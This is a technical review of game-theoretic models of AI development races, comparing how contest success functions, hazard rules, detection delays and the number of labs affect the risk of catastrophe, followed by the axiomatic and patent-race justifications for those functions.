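The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's charts (β = 0.3, κ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.2). The risks come from adding up the hazard over the course of the race, which totals (β + γ/2 − λ₀)/κ at the upper bound.

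| Decisiveness, γ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Risk of disaster at the lower bound | Risk of disaster at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

With γ at 0, each firm gets half of its own prize whatever its rival does. It still accepts a 22% risk, because better technology makes the prize larger. Any risk above that comes from the contest. The upper bound rises slowly but without limit as γ grows. Once γ is large, doubling it raises the bound by only about 1.7 units.

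When γ is below about 1.8, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the upper bound. In steeper contests, one firm stops earlier and the other continues alone, but also stops before the bound. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.1, the firms stop at about 3.9 and 4.2, and the risk is 88% instead of 94%. The first firm gives up part of its share by stopping early, but its rival soon has most of the prize and so has less reason to continue, which ends the danger sooner.

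### Why a steep contest first encourages and then discourages

As the contest becomes steeper, the lower bound rises from 1.01 to a peak of about 1.97 near γ = 0.65, then falls to 1.60 at γ = 2. Fudenberg and Koh attribute the fall to discouragement, because a laggard in a steep contest gains almost no extra share by advancing.

The formula for the lower bound, however, describes the leading firm. A little decisiveness gives that firm a reason to extend its lead, but with a lot of decisiveness it already has nearly the whole prize and gains little by going further.

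The same argument applies to a laggard that could still advance, because under the logistic form a small step by either firm shifts the shares by the same amount. If the gap between the firms is one unit, the laggard's share rises by 12 percentage points per unit of technology when γ is 0.5, 22 points when γ is 1.5, and 7 points when γ is 4. A laggard therefore has the strongest reason to catch up when the contest is moderately steep. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the laggard never faces this choice, because a firm falls behind only by stopping and cannot restart.

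### Safer technology can mean a longer race

At the upper bound, firms stop when the hazard reaches β + γ/2, regardless of its starting level. If safety research halves λ₀, every level of technology becomes half as dangerous, but firms may develop the technology much further. When γ is 1, halving λ₀ moves the upper bound from 3.47 to 5.20 and raises the risk of disaster there from 78% to 83%.

This result depends on the logistic form. If the firms' shares followed the ratio form with power α, the contest would add α/(2t) to the gain from advancing instead of a constant γ/2, and α/(2t) shrinks as t rises. A power of 3.47 gives the same upper bound as the logistic form at the original hazard, but when the hazard halves, the bound moves only to 4.74 and the risk falls slightly, to 76%. Safety research also does worse under the logistic form than under the ratio form in Polborn's race.

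The ratio form is also hard to apply to arrival dates, since the ratio of two dates depends on when the clock starts.

### When rivals notice a stop too late

The upper bound can fail if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then loses market share while its unaware rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. Each firm prefers the other to stop first, so the race becomes a war of attrition. If detection is fast enough, the race still ends in every equilibrium, but the firms overshoot the upper bound by an amount proportional to the average delay. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

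Fudenberg and Koh calculate the dividing line for a simpler profit function without a contest success function. A firm's profit rises at rate a with its own technology and falls at rate b with its rival's. With a constant hazard λ above a and a discount rate r, racing forever is an equilibrium if the rate of detection is below

ra / (λ − a + b)

With r = 0.1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and λ = 1, this means an average delay of more than 15 units of time, whereas disaster arrives after one unit on average.

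The formula also shows roughly how decisiveness affects the critical delay. In a logistic contest between level firms, a corresponds to β + γ/2 and b to γ/2, so Fudenberg and Koh's numbers match a contest with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. Doubling γ to 1 lowers the critical delay from 15 units to 10, so detection must be faster in a more decisive contest. The match is approximate because it holds only while the firms are close.

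Distrust is more damaging than delay in this example. Suppose the average delay is two units and each firm fears that its rival may never be willing to stop. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, racing forever is the only equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may race forever or both stop at once. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, though two willing firms may still fail to coordinate.

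Faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop. When each firm puts the chance at about 8%, stopping together is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. With shorter delays, a firm would do better to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, so the agreement fails. It becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because stopping first is then worth the risk.

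In the follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The equilibria depend on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point. Moving at the pace of safety research is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and racing is an equilibrium if it is at most (1 − g)a. Between these values, both are equilibria.

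Substituting the logistic slopes again turns these limits into (1 − g)β and (1 − g)(β + γ/2). On this approximation, firms that can see each other's progress can still pace themselves in a more decisive contest, but racing can persist at higher levels of danger.

Decisiveness matters more when firms keep their internal models secret. In the same paper, a firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and at intermediate levels of danger firms keep pacing only if the lag between development and deployment is short enough. The lead is worth more in a more decisive contest, so pacing then requires a shorter lag.

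### How fast to go

Gan studies labs that choose a speed instead of a stopping point. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research. A lab that devotes a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner, but has less time to accumulate safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

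If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The chance that lab 1 wins depends on the arrival dates, T:

p₁ = exp(−κT₁) / Σexp(−κTⱼ)

Let V be the amount by which total hazard would fall if every lab arrived one month later. With N labs, a month's delay by one lab reduces the hazard by V/N. Discounting over that month lowers the value of the lab's stake by a proportion r. The delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning, by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N) when the labs are level. This lower chance reduces the value of the lab's whole stake, Πp + B, by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

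The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The three terms on the right are discounting, shared hazard and the contest. The shared hazard term appears because a lab bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only 1/N of the safety benefit to the industry. Gan's baseline has three labs, with r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

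A rule that set the same research share for all the labs would require V to be only 0.25%. Moving every arrival date together does not change any lab's chance of winning, and the labs would count the whole reduction in hazard. The takeoff period would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

The next table shows what happens to three racing labs as decisiveness changes. These are scenario calculations, not forecasts.

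| Decisiveness, κ | A one-year lead multiplies the odds by | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed-blind prize) | 1 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 (half the baseline) | 1.6 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.075 (baseline) | 2.5 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 (double the baseline) | 6.1 | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

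More than half of the increase occurs as the prize's sensitivity to speed rises from zero to half its baseline value. The race can therefore be very dangerous even when a full year's lead only modestly improves a lab's odds of winning.

In the last row, the labs have reached their top speed. They use 5% of their computing power for safety, a share the model holds fixed, and none for customers. Even the all-pay rule would leave the probability at 81%. A lab that gave up on the prize and slowed down would raise the value of its remaining business by about half, but a one-in-three chance of the prize doubles the value of its stake.

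The two uses of κ are easy to confuse. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with γ = 1, doubling κ makes the hazard grow faster, so firms stop sooner and the risk at the upper bound falls from 78% to 53%. In Gan's model, doubling κ makes a lead more valuable and raises the risk from 75% to 81%. Gan also uses γ for the growth of research capacity, while Fudenberg and Koh use it for decisiveness.

### How much of the result the calibration builds in

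Gan assumes that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. He does not estimate κ from data on how a lead affects competition between AI companies. Two other key numbers, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe, are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

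At the assumed speed, V is 8.3% a month. Discounting and shared hazard account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the remaining 7.5%, which is 94% of the difference between the racing hurdle and the hurdle under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the 94% figure. It shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether real competition is that strong.

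The assumed speed also determines only the product of κ and π, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed can produce the same race as a small prize that depends strongly on it. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, κ would have to be 0.15, and a one-year lead would multiply the odds by 6. If it made up three quarters, κ would be 0.05, and the same lead would multiply the odds by 1.8.

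The fitted value of κ depends heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, V at the assumed speed falls to 1.7%. The condition for V then implies a κ of about 0.01, which means a one-year lead multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The market is the same, but the labs have less to gain from slowing down, so a much weaker contest is enough to make them race. When the assumed probability is below about 11.8%, discounting and shared hazard alone make the labs go faster than the assumed speed, and no value of κ fits.

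The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Gan shows that the contest still matters when this happens. With κ still at 0.075 and a 12-month takeoff, the labs race at top speed and the probability of catastrophe is 79%. With a 36-month takeoff, they spend 33% on capability research and the probability is 66%.

Small errors in κ would have large effects on the predicted speed of the race. Labs spend 25% of their computing power on capability research when κ is 0.061 and 75% when it is 0.082. The probability of catastrophe varies less, from 66% to 79%.

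### The order of removal

Gan also asks how much of the gap between the 75% risk from racing and the 6% risk under a common rule comes from the contest, and the answer depends on which force he removes first.

| | Labs compete for the prize on speed | Speed-blind prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the hazard from its own research | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of it | 33% | 6% |

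Removing the contest and making each lab count all the hazard from its own research together lower the risk from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab first counts all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

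The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard from its research needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to make up for a lower chance of winning the prize. The contest adds 7.5% to its hurdle, compared with 2.5% for a lab that counts all of the hazard. Under either force alone, labs devote little of their computing power to capability research, about 0.3% without the contest and 3% without the shared-hazard problem.

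In the version where a full-speed race has a 25% probability of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the shared-hazard problem becomes the larger cause. The finding that the contest is the main cause therefore depends on assuming that a full-speed race is extremely dangerous.

### Slowing down, audits and open publication

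In Gan's model, a single cautious lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the pace a common rule would set, the others reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That lab could also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not last.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged. If audits led every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but the same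 safety spending under a common rule would cut it to 4%.

If labs published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace. Every lab would work from the same frontier, so none could arrive ahead of the others and the contest would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would take the full hazard into account. Gan warns that real open-source releases come with a delay, that labs keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish.

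These results assume that each lab sets one speed for the whole period, so labs in Gan's model cannot slow down when they see a rival do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of response ends the race. If labs could monitor one another's research and adjust to it, one lab's restraint might achieve more than it does in Gan's model.

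## The number of developers, and other assumptions that change the answer

The models differ on whether more developers make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually raise the risk, while Polborn finds that a race between two developers is the worst case when the prize is small compared with a catastrophe. Polborn also uses a different contest success function, but the results differ mainly because the models use different hazard rules.

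### Adding developers to the common race

In the worked race, only the winner's safety counts. If n equal developers choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. The slope of the logistic form at that point is m(n − 1)/n², and the first-order condition gives

s = min(1, n/(mη(n − 1)))

The same steps for the ratio form give

s = min(1, nx/(n + αη(n − 1)))

The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and capability is 1. The lottery contest and the logistic race with m = 3.2 match when there are two developers.

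| Developers | Lottery contest | Logistic, m = 3.2 | Logistic, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 38% | 48% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 70% |
| 10 | 45% | 61% | 75% |

With more rivals, each developer is less likely to win. A small cut in safety does harm only if the developer that made it wins, so that developer expects less harm from it. The cut also raises the developer's chance of winning by less, but this benefit shrinks more slowly. Going from two developers to three reduces the expected harm by a third and the benefit by only a ninth.

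Adding a third developer can also make a completely safe race risky. With m = 2, two developers take every precaution, but three accept a 17% risk. Under the all-pay rule, two equal developers already take no precautions, so adding a third has no effect.

Adding a third developer raises risk under both the ratio and logistic forms, by about 7 percentage points in the lottery contest (a ratio form) and 17 in the matching logistic race. The increase is smaller in the lottery contest because cutting precautions has diminishing returns only under the ratio form.

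### Why two developers can be the worst case

In Polborn's race, the least restrained developer sets the risk for everyone. The left-hand side of the condition for restraint is α(N − 1)π/[N(N + π)], where N is the number of developers and π is the prize for the developer that most wants to win. The larger this expression is, the harder restraint is to sustain. Adding a third developer increases it only if π is greater than 1, adding a fourth only if π is greater than 5, and adding a fifth only if π is greater than 11.

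Here too, extra rivals reduce what a developer could gain from recklessness, but they barely change what it could lose. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," so a developer that triggers a catastrophe suffers the full loss whether or not it was going to win.

The result therefore depends on whether π can exceed 1. A developer with a π of 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and a gamble with equal chances of winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse such a gamble. That is plausible if the catastrophe is human extinction, but he also applies the model to lesser catastrophes, such as AI rapidly replacing most traditional jobs. A company might well value winning more than it fears those. A π of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, so the enmity of 0.9 in the table above is far outside the range in which two developers are always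 the worst case.

Polborn's formula also overstates how much extra developers help, because it only ensures that no developer would gain from a small increase in strength. With π = 0.1, α = 30 and a linear risk, it puts the lowest sustainable risk at 42% for two developers and 21% for ten. But at 21%, one of the ten could increase its strength by 10% and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, which would be worth the added danger. If developers must not gain from larger increases either, the lowest sustainable risk for ten developers is 34%.

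### Changing one assumption at a time

Changing only the hazard rule, which determines whose safety counts, can reverse the effect of adding developers. The next table shows this, using logistic odds throughout. When the least careful developer sets the risk, there are several equilibria, and the table gives the safest one.

| Developers | Enmity 0.4, m = 10: winner's safety counts | Enmity 0.4, m = 10: least careful developer's counts | Enmity 0.9, m = 5: winner's safety counts | Enmity 0.9, m = 5: least careful developer's counts |
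|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 56% | 51% |
| 3 | 63% | 18% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 12% | 70% | 61% |
| 10 | 72% | 0% | 75% | 53% |

At an enmity of 0.4, adding developers raises the risk under one hazard rule and lowers it under the other. At 0.9, adding a third and a fourth developer raises the risk under both rules, but adding many more eventually lowers it if the least careful developer sets the risk.

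In Polborn's race, adding developers lowers the minimum risk under both the ratio and logistic forms of the contest success function. With π = 0.1 and a danger of 0.1 per unit of strength, the minimum risk with two developers is 6.7% under both the ratio form with α = 3 and the logistic form with m = 4.5. A third developer lowers it to 6.1% under the ratio form and 3.3% under the logistic form, and a fourth lowers it to 5.3% and zero. The number of developers matters more under the logistic form in both races, whether extra developers lower or raise the risk.

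The hazard rule also matters when there are only two developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues study races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way, so the loser's precautions count too. If the winner's safety has a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, each developer's safety level is the earlier result multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

With equal weights and an enmity of 0.9, this factor is 0.55, so safety falls by almost half. A developer that cuts its precautions still gets the full improvement in its odds of winning, but its choice now accounts for only half of the danger.

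The next table applies four hazard rules to two equal developers in a logistic race with m = 5 and enmity at 0.9.

| What determines the risk | Safety of each developer | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety | 0.44 | 56% |
| Average of both developers' safety | 0.24 | 76% |
| Least careful developer's safety | 0.49 at most | 51% at least |
| A separate risk from each developer | 0.49 | 76% |

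The developers in the last row are slightly more careful than those in the first, but the race is more dangerous because two technologies can fail instead of one. Predictions of how careful developers will be are therefore not enough to rank races by risk.

### More teams with unequal capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ. The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(nη), capped at 1. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + η(n − 1)), also capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the capability gap between the two strongest teams.

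The table gives the average risk at an enmity of 0.9, using their formulas.

| Importance of capability and information | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, no capabilities known | 0% | 26% | 56% |
| μ = 2, each knows its own | 30% | 46% | 64% |
| μ = 2, all public | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| μ = 8, no capabilities known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 8, each knows its own | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
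| μ = 8, all public | 11% | 16% | 24% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. When capabilities are private and matter a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams did not know one another's capabilities.

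When nobody knows any team's capability, the number of teams matters more under the all-pay rule than under the logistic form. With μ at 0.8, two teams behave exactly as they would in a logistic race with m = 5, and the risk is 56%. With ten teams, the risk is 91% under the all-pay rule and 75% under the logistic form. Capabilities have a ceiling in the all-pay race, so the best of ten teams are usually bunched just below it, and a team can overtake several others with a small cut in safety. Luck in a logistic race has no ceiling, so the winner is often well ahead of the runner-up even in a large field.

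### What a new developer brings with it

An extra lab may add a new source of danger, or it may divide existing work. Gan calculates both cases for labs competing on arrival dates. In his main version, if all labs have the same research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of four labs is less dangerous than each of three. The alternative fixes each lab's hazard, so a new lab adds to the total. The figures for two, four and five labs in the last two columns come from solving his condition for that case.

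| Labs | Research share, industry hazard fixed | Probability of catastrophe | Research share, hazard per lab fixed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 35% | 87% |

If the industry's hazard stays fixed as labs are added, each lab counts a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. A lab would accept a month's delay in return for a 5.0% reduction in hazard when there are two labs, but would need 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

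With each lab's hazard fixed, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs. With more than three, each lab is less likely to win the prize, but the business it would lose in a catastrophe is worth just as much. Each lab races as hard in a field of five as in a field of two, but five labs are much more dangerous because each adds its own hazard. A regulator who tracked only each lab's research computing power would miss this difference.

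Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab brings its own computing power. A merger and a ban both leave one fewer competitor, but they require different calculations because a merger pools two labs' resources, while a ban removes one lab's resources.

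The new developer's priorities matter as well. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety first could improve outcomes in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. In Polborn's basic race, a cautious newcomer that valued winning at all would loosen its restrictions until it matched the others. Polborn notes that if strength costs money, a developer that cares much less about winning may stay behind instead.

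Sunk costs also affect how the number of competitors relates to danger. Suppose developers buy speed in a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, lose the money whether or not they win, and ignore the risk of disaster. Two developers spend 0.25 each, three spend 0.22 each and four spend 0.19 each, so total spending rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and then 0.75. More competitors therefore make this race safer if danger depends on the fastest developer, but more dangerous if it depends on total spending.

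Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game in groups of three to five. Each model played a company that chose between safe and faster unsafe development in each round. The company with the most progress won the prize, but it could then lose everything it had earned because of its unsafe choices. The rate of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. These results are weak evidence about strategic behaviour, since some models recalled the rules well but could not keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs.

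### Which differences come from the function

The main models differ in several assumptions at once.

| Model | Contest success function | Hazard rule | Cost of going faster | What competitors choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All-pay | Winner's safety | Less safety if they win | Safety level |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Logistic | Winner's safety, or a weighted average | Less safety | Safety level |
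| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Logistic | Winner's safety | Less safety if they win | Pause or race |
| Polborn | Ratio form | Least restrained developer | More danger for everyone, if at the frontier | Strength of technology |
| Jensen and colleagues | Lottery contest | Winner alone, or every developer | Price of compute, and less safety | Compute for performance and for safety |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Ratio form | None | Investment lost whether they win or not | Investment |
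| Gan | Logistic, over arrival dates | Sum of all labs' hazards | More danger for everyone | Share of compute for research |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | None specified | How far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research | More danger for everyone, if at the frontier | Speed at every date |

The clearest comparison is between the model of Armstrong and colleagues and the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which replaces only the all-pay rule. The contest success function therefore explains why Emery-Xu and colleagues find lower risk when luck matters.

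Armstrong and colleagues' model differs from Polborn's in both the contest success function and the hazard rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the function. With equal developers, replacing the ratio form with the logistic form changes how much an extra developer matters, but whether the extra developer helps or harms depends on the hazard rule and the size of the prize. For safety research in Polborn's race, by contrast, the hazard rule stays the same and the function alone determines whether developers cancel out the benefit or more than cancel it out.

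Gan's 75% risk and Polborn's 6.7% are not evidence about the logistic and ratio forms either, because Gan's figure is a calibration target and Polborn's depends on the size of the prize.

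## What axioms and random processes justify each function

The contest success function can change a prediction even when every other assumption stays the same, so modellers need a reason to prefer one function to another. Economists have justified these functions in two ways. Some start from axioms, which are general properties a contest might have, and work out which functions satisfy them. Others describe a random process, such as a search for a discovery, and calculate each competitor's chance of winning.

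### From independence to a share rule

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both the ratio form and the logistic form from axioms. The table gives the axioms the two forms share, largely as *Parametric Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) states them. Here eᵢ is competitor i's effort or performance, pᵢ is its chance of winning, and M is any smaller group of the competitors.

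| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σpᵢ = 1 | Exactly one competitor wins |
| Monotonicity | pᵢ rises with eᵢ and falls with eⱼ | Effort helps whoever makes it and hurts rivals |
| Anonymity | Swapping eᵢ and eⱼ swaps pᵢ and pⱼ | Only effort matters, not identity |
| Consistency | pᵢ within M = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over M) | If some competitors leave, the rest keep the same odds against one another |
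| Independence | pᵢ within M depends only on efforts within M | The efforts of absent rivals have no effect |

Skaperdas describes independence as the key axiom. Under this axiom, the chances of the labs still in the contest don't depend on the past effort of a lab that has left. For example, if three labs have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and the third leaves, the other two keep their odds of 5 to 3, so their chances become 62.5% and 37.5%.

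The last two axioms almost determine the formula. Take one competitor as a yardstick and hold its effort fixed. Let f(e) be the odds that a competitor with effort e has against the yardstick when only the two of them compete. By independence, these odds depend on nobody else's effort. By consistency, they stay the same when others join the contest. Each competitor's chance is therefore f(eᵢ) times the yardstick's chance, and since all the chances add up to 1,

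pᵢ = f(eᵢ) / Σf(eⱼ)

Under this share rule, each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total of f. Suppose one lab has 2 to 1 odds of beating the yardstick and another has 3 to 1 odds. In a three-way contest, the first lab's chance of winning is 1/3, the second lab's is 1/2, and the yardstick's is 1/6.

The argument needs at least three competitors, because a contest between two has no absent rivals. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the odds between two competitors are exp[(e₁ − e₂)/(e₁ + e₂)]. Multiplying both efforts by the same factor leaves these odds unchanged, yet the rule is not a ratio form. Under this rule, a competitor whose rival makes no effort wins only 73% of the time. Several models of AI races have two developers, so the axioms support their formulas only if the same rule should also apply to races with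 more developers.

### Two kinds of invariance

The share rule leaves f open, and scale invariance narrows it to a power. If multiplying everyone's effort by λ changes nobody's chances, then f(λe)/f(e) has to be the same for every e. Suppose that doubling effort triples f. Doubling it again must triple f again, so quadrupling effort multiplies f by nine. In general,

F(λe) = F(λ)F(e), where F(e) = f(e)/f(1)

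The only continuous, increasing solution is F(e) = e^α, which gives the ratio form.

Translation invariance leads to the logistic form in the same way. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort changes nobody's chances, and one extra unit triples f, then two extra units must multiply f by nine. The general condition is F(e + D) = F(e)F(D), where F(e) = f(e)/f(0), and its solution is F(e) = exp(me).

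Some functions lie between the ratio and logistic forms. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes the whole family that satisfies a mixture of the two invariances, with Skaperdas's forms as special cases. A simple example is f(e) = (e + c)^α, where c might stand for technology that every lab already has. This is the ratio form when c is zero, and it approaches the logistic form as c and α grow in proportion.

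Scale invariance also explains why a competitor that makes no effort has no chance under the ratio form. Suppose only one competitor makes any effort. Doubling its effort doubles everyone's, because twice zero is zero, so by scale invariance its chance of winning stays the same. But by monotonicity its chance must rise unless it is already 100%. It must therefore be 100%, which leaves the others with no chance.

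Yu relaxes scale invariance to let competitors start with an advantage that does not come from effort. The new axiom applies only to the relative effects that competitors' efforts have on one another's chances, and it leads to

f(e) = b + a·e^α

where b is a headstart. Suppose three labs have efforts of 2, 1 and 0, with a, b and α all equal to 1. Their chances are 50%, 33% and 17%. If all three double their efforts, the chances become 56%, 33% and 11%, because the headstarts now matter less. For a lab that pauses research but keeps its existing models, a headstart is more realistic than a chance of zero.

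Yu also gives an axiom that singles out the lottery contest, with or without headstarts. It requires that moving effort from one competitor to another leave everyone else's chances unchanged. Suppose three labs each have one unit of computing power and two of them pool theirs. In a lottery contest without headstarts, the third lab's chance stays at one in three. If effort is instead raised to the power 2, that chance falls to one in five, because concentrated effort is more effective. A modeller who chooses a power other than 1 therefore also assumes that a merger changes other labs' chances.

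### Unequal competitors and another difference form

Anonymity is a strong assumption if one lab has better researchers than another. Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions: an extension*, drop it and obtain a weighted ratio form:

pᵢ = aᵢeᵢ^α / Σaⱼeⱼ^α

A lab with a weight of 2 has 2-to-1 odds of beating a rival that makes the same effort but has a weight of 1. In the logistic form, a weight has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to performance. Capability already has this effect in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model.

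Riis and Clark's version of independence also treats a competitor that makes no effort as if it were absent. Rai and Sarin point out that the logistic form violates this condition. Suppose three labs each have an effort of 1 and m is 1. If the third lab cuts its effort to zero, the other two labs' chances rise from 33% to 42% each. If it leaves the contest, they rise to 50% each. So under the logistic form, pausing a lab raises its rivals' chances less than closing it does.

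None of this shows that real contests satisfy the axioms. Rai and Sarin propose a rule based on the axiom that chances of winning stay the same when everyone's effort and inherent strength grow by the same factor. They admit that they have no genuine justification for the axiom, and say that the earlier papers had none for theirs either.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, object to consistency. A football team may have no chance of winning a tournament and still be able to beat another weak team, but under consistency a competitor with no chance against the whole field has no chance against anyone who has some. They replace it with an axiom about pairs:

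ln(odds of k against j when they meet alone) = pₖ − pⱼ

where pₖ and pⱼ are their chances against the whole field. Together with probability and monotonicity, this leads to a rule in which a competitor's chance depends on how far its impact, h(e), exceeds the average. For two competitors the rule is

p₁ = ½ + ½[h(e₁) − h(e₂)]

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Unlike the logistic form, it makes victory certain once the lead is large enough. It can also be scale invariant, if h is a logarithm. With h(e) = ln e, a competitor is sure to win once it makes about 2.7 times its rival's effort.

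The pairwise axiom has odd consequences. It implies that a competitor with almost no chance against the full field would still beat a near-certain winner 27% of the time if the two competed alone. It also gives logistic odds for two competitors taken from a larger field, even though the rule for a contest with only two competitors is linear.

### Patent races and innovation tournaments

A ratio-form contest can describe the outcome of a patent race. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm's research spending determines its hazard rate, the rate at which it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If firm i's hazard rate is hᵢ, the chance that it makes the discovery first is hᵢ/Σhⱼ, regardless of when the discovery comes. A hazard rate proportional to effort e gives the lottery contest, and one proportional to e^α gives the ratio form.

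Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe worked out in 2003 when the two games are strategically the same. As Jia and colleagues report, a firm's payoff in the patent race is

v·f(eᵢ) / [Σf(eⱼ) + r] − eᵢ

where v is the prize, f(e) is the hazard rate and r is the discount rate. The race matches a ratio-form contest only as r approaches zero, and only if α is at most 1. The prize must also be no larger than n²/(n − 1) for n firms, or 4 for two firms, in units where an effort of 1 produces the highest possible hazard rate.

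Scale invariance fails under discounting because effort brings the discovery forward as well as improving a firm's odds, and an earlier prize is worth more to both firms. If two firms each have a hazard rate of 10% a month and discount the future at 1% a month, each expects 47.6% of the prize's value instead of the 50% it would expect without discounting. If both double their hazard rates, each expects 48.8%.

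The patent race also assumes that past work doesn't help, so a firm that has searched for two years is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. If success instead takes many steps, luck averages out. Suppose one developer completes 1.2 steps a month on average and its rival completes 1.0. The faster one wins 54.5% of the time in a one-step race, 66% in a ten-step race and 90% in a hundred-step race. The same difference in speed is therefore much more decisive in a race made up of many small advances than in a search for one breakthrough.

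An innovation tournament rewards the best idea instead of the earliest. In Baye and Hoppe's version, each firm pays for a number of independent trials, each trial produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all trials, exactly as in a lottery contest. A firm that runs 60 trials against a rival's 50 wins with probability 60/110, or 54.5%.

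That result depends on all trials being independent and equally promising. If each of one firm's trials is as good as the best of two by its rival, each counts as two trials, which gives the weighted form of Riis and Clark. If trials become harder to add as spending grows, the exponent on spending is below 1. In the basic tournament the prize isn't fixed, because more trials raise the expected value of the winning idea. Baye and Hoppe show how to adapt the model to a fixed prize.

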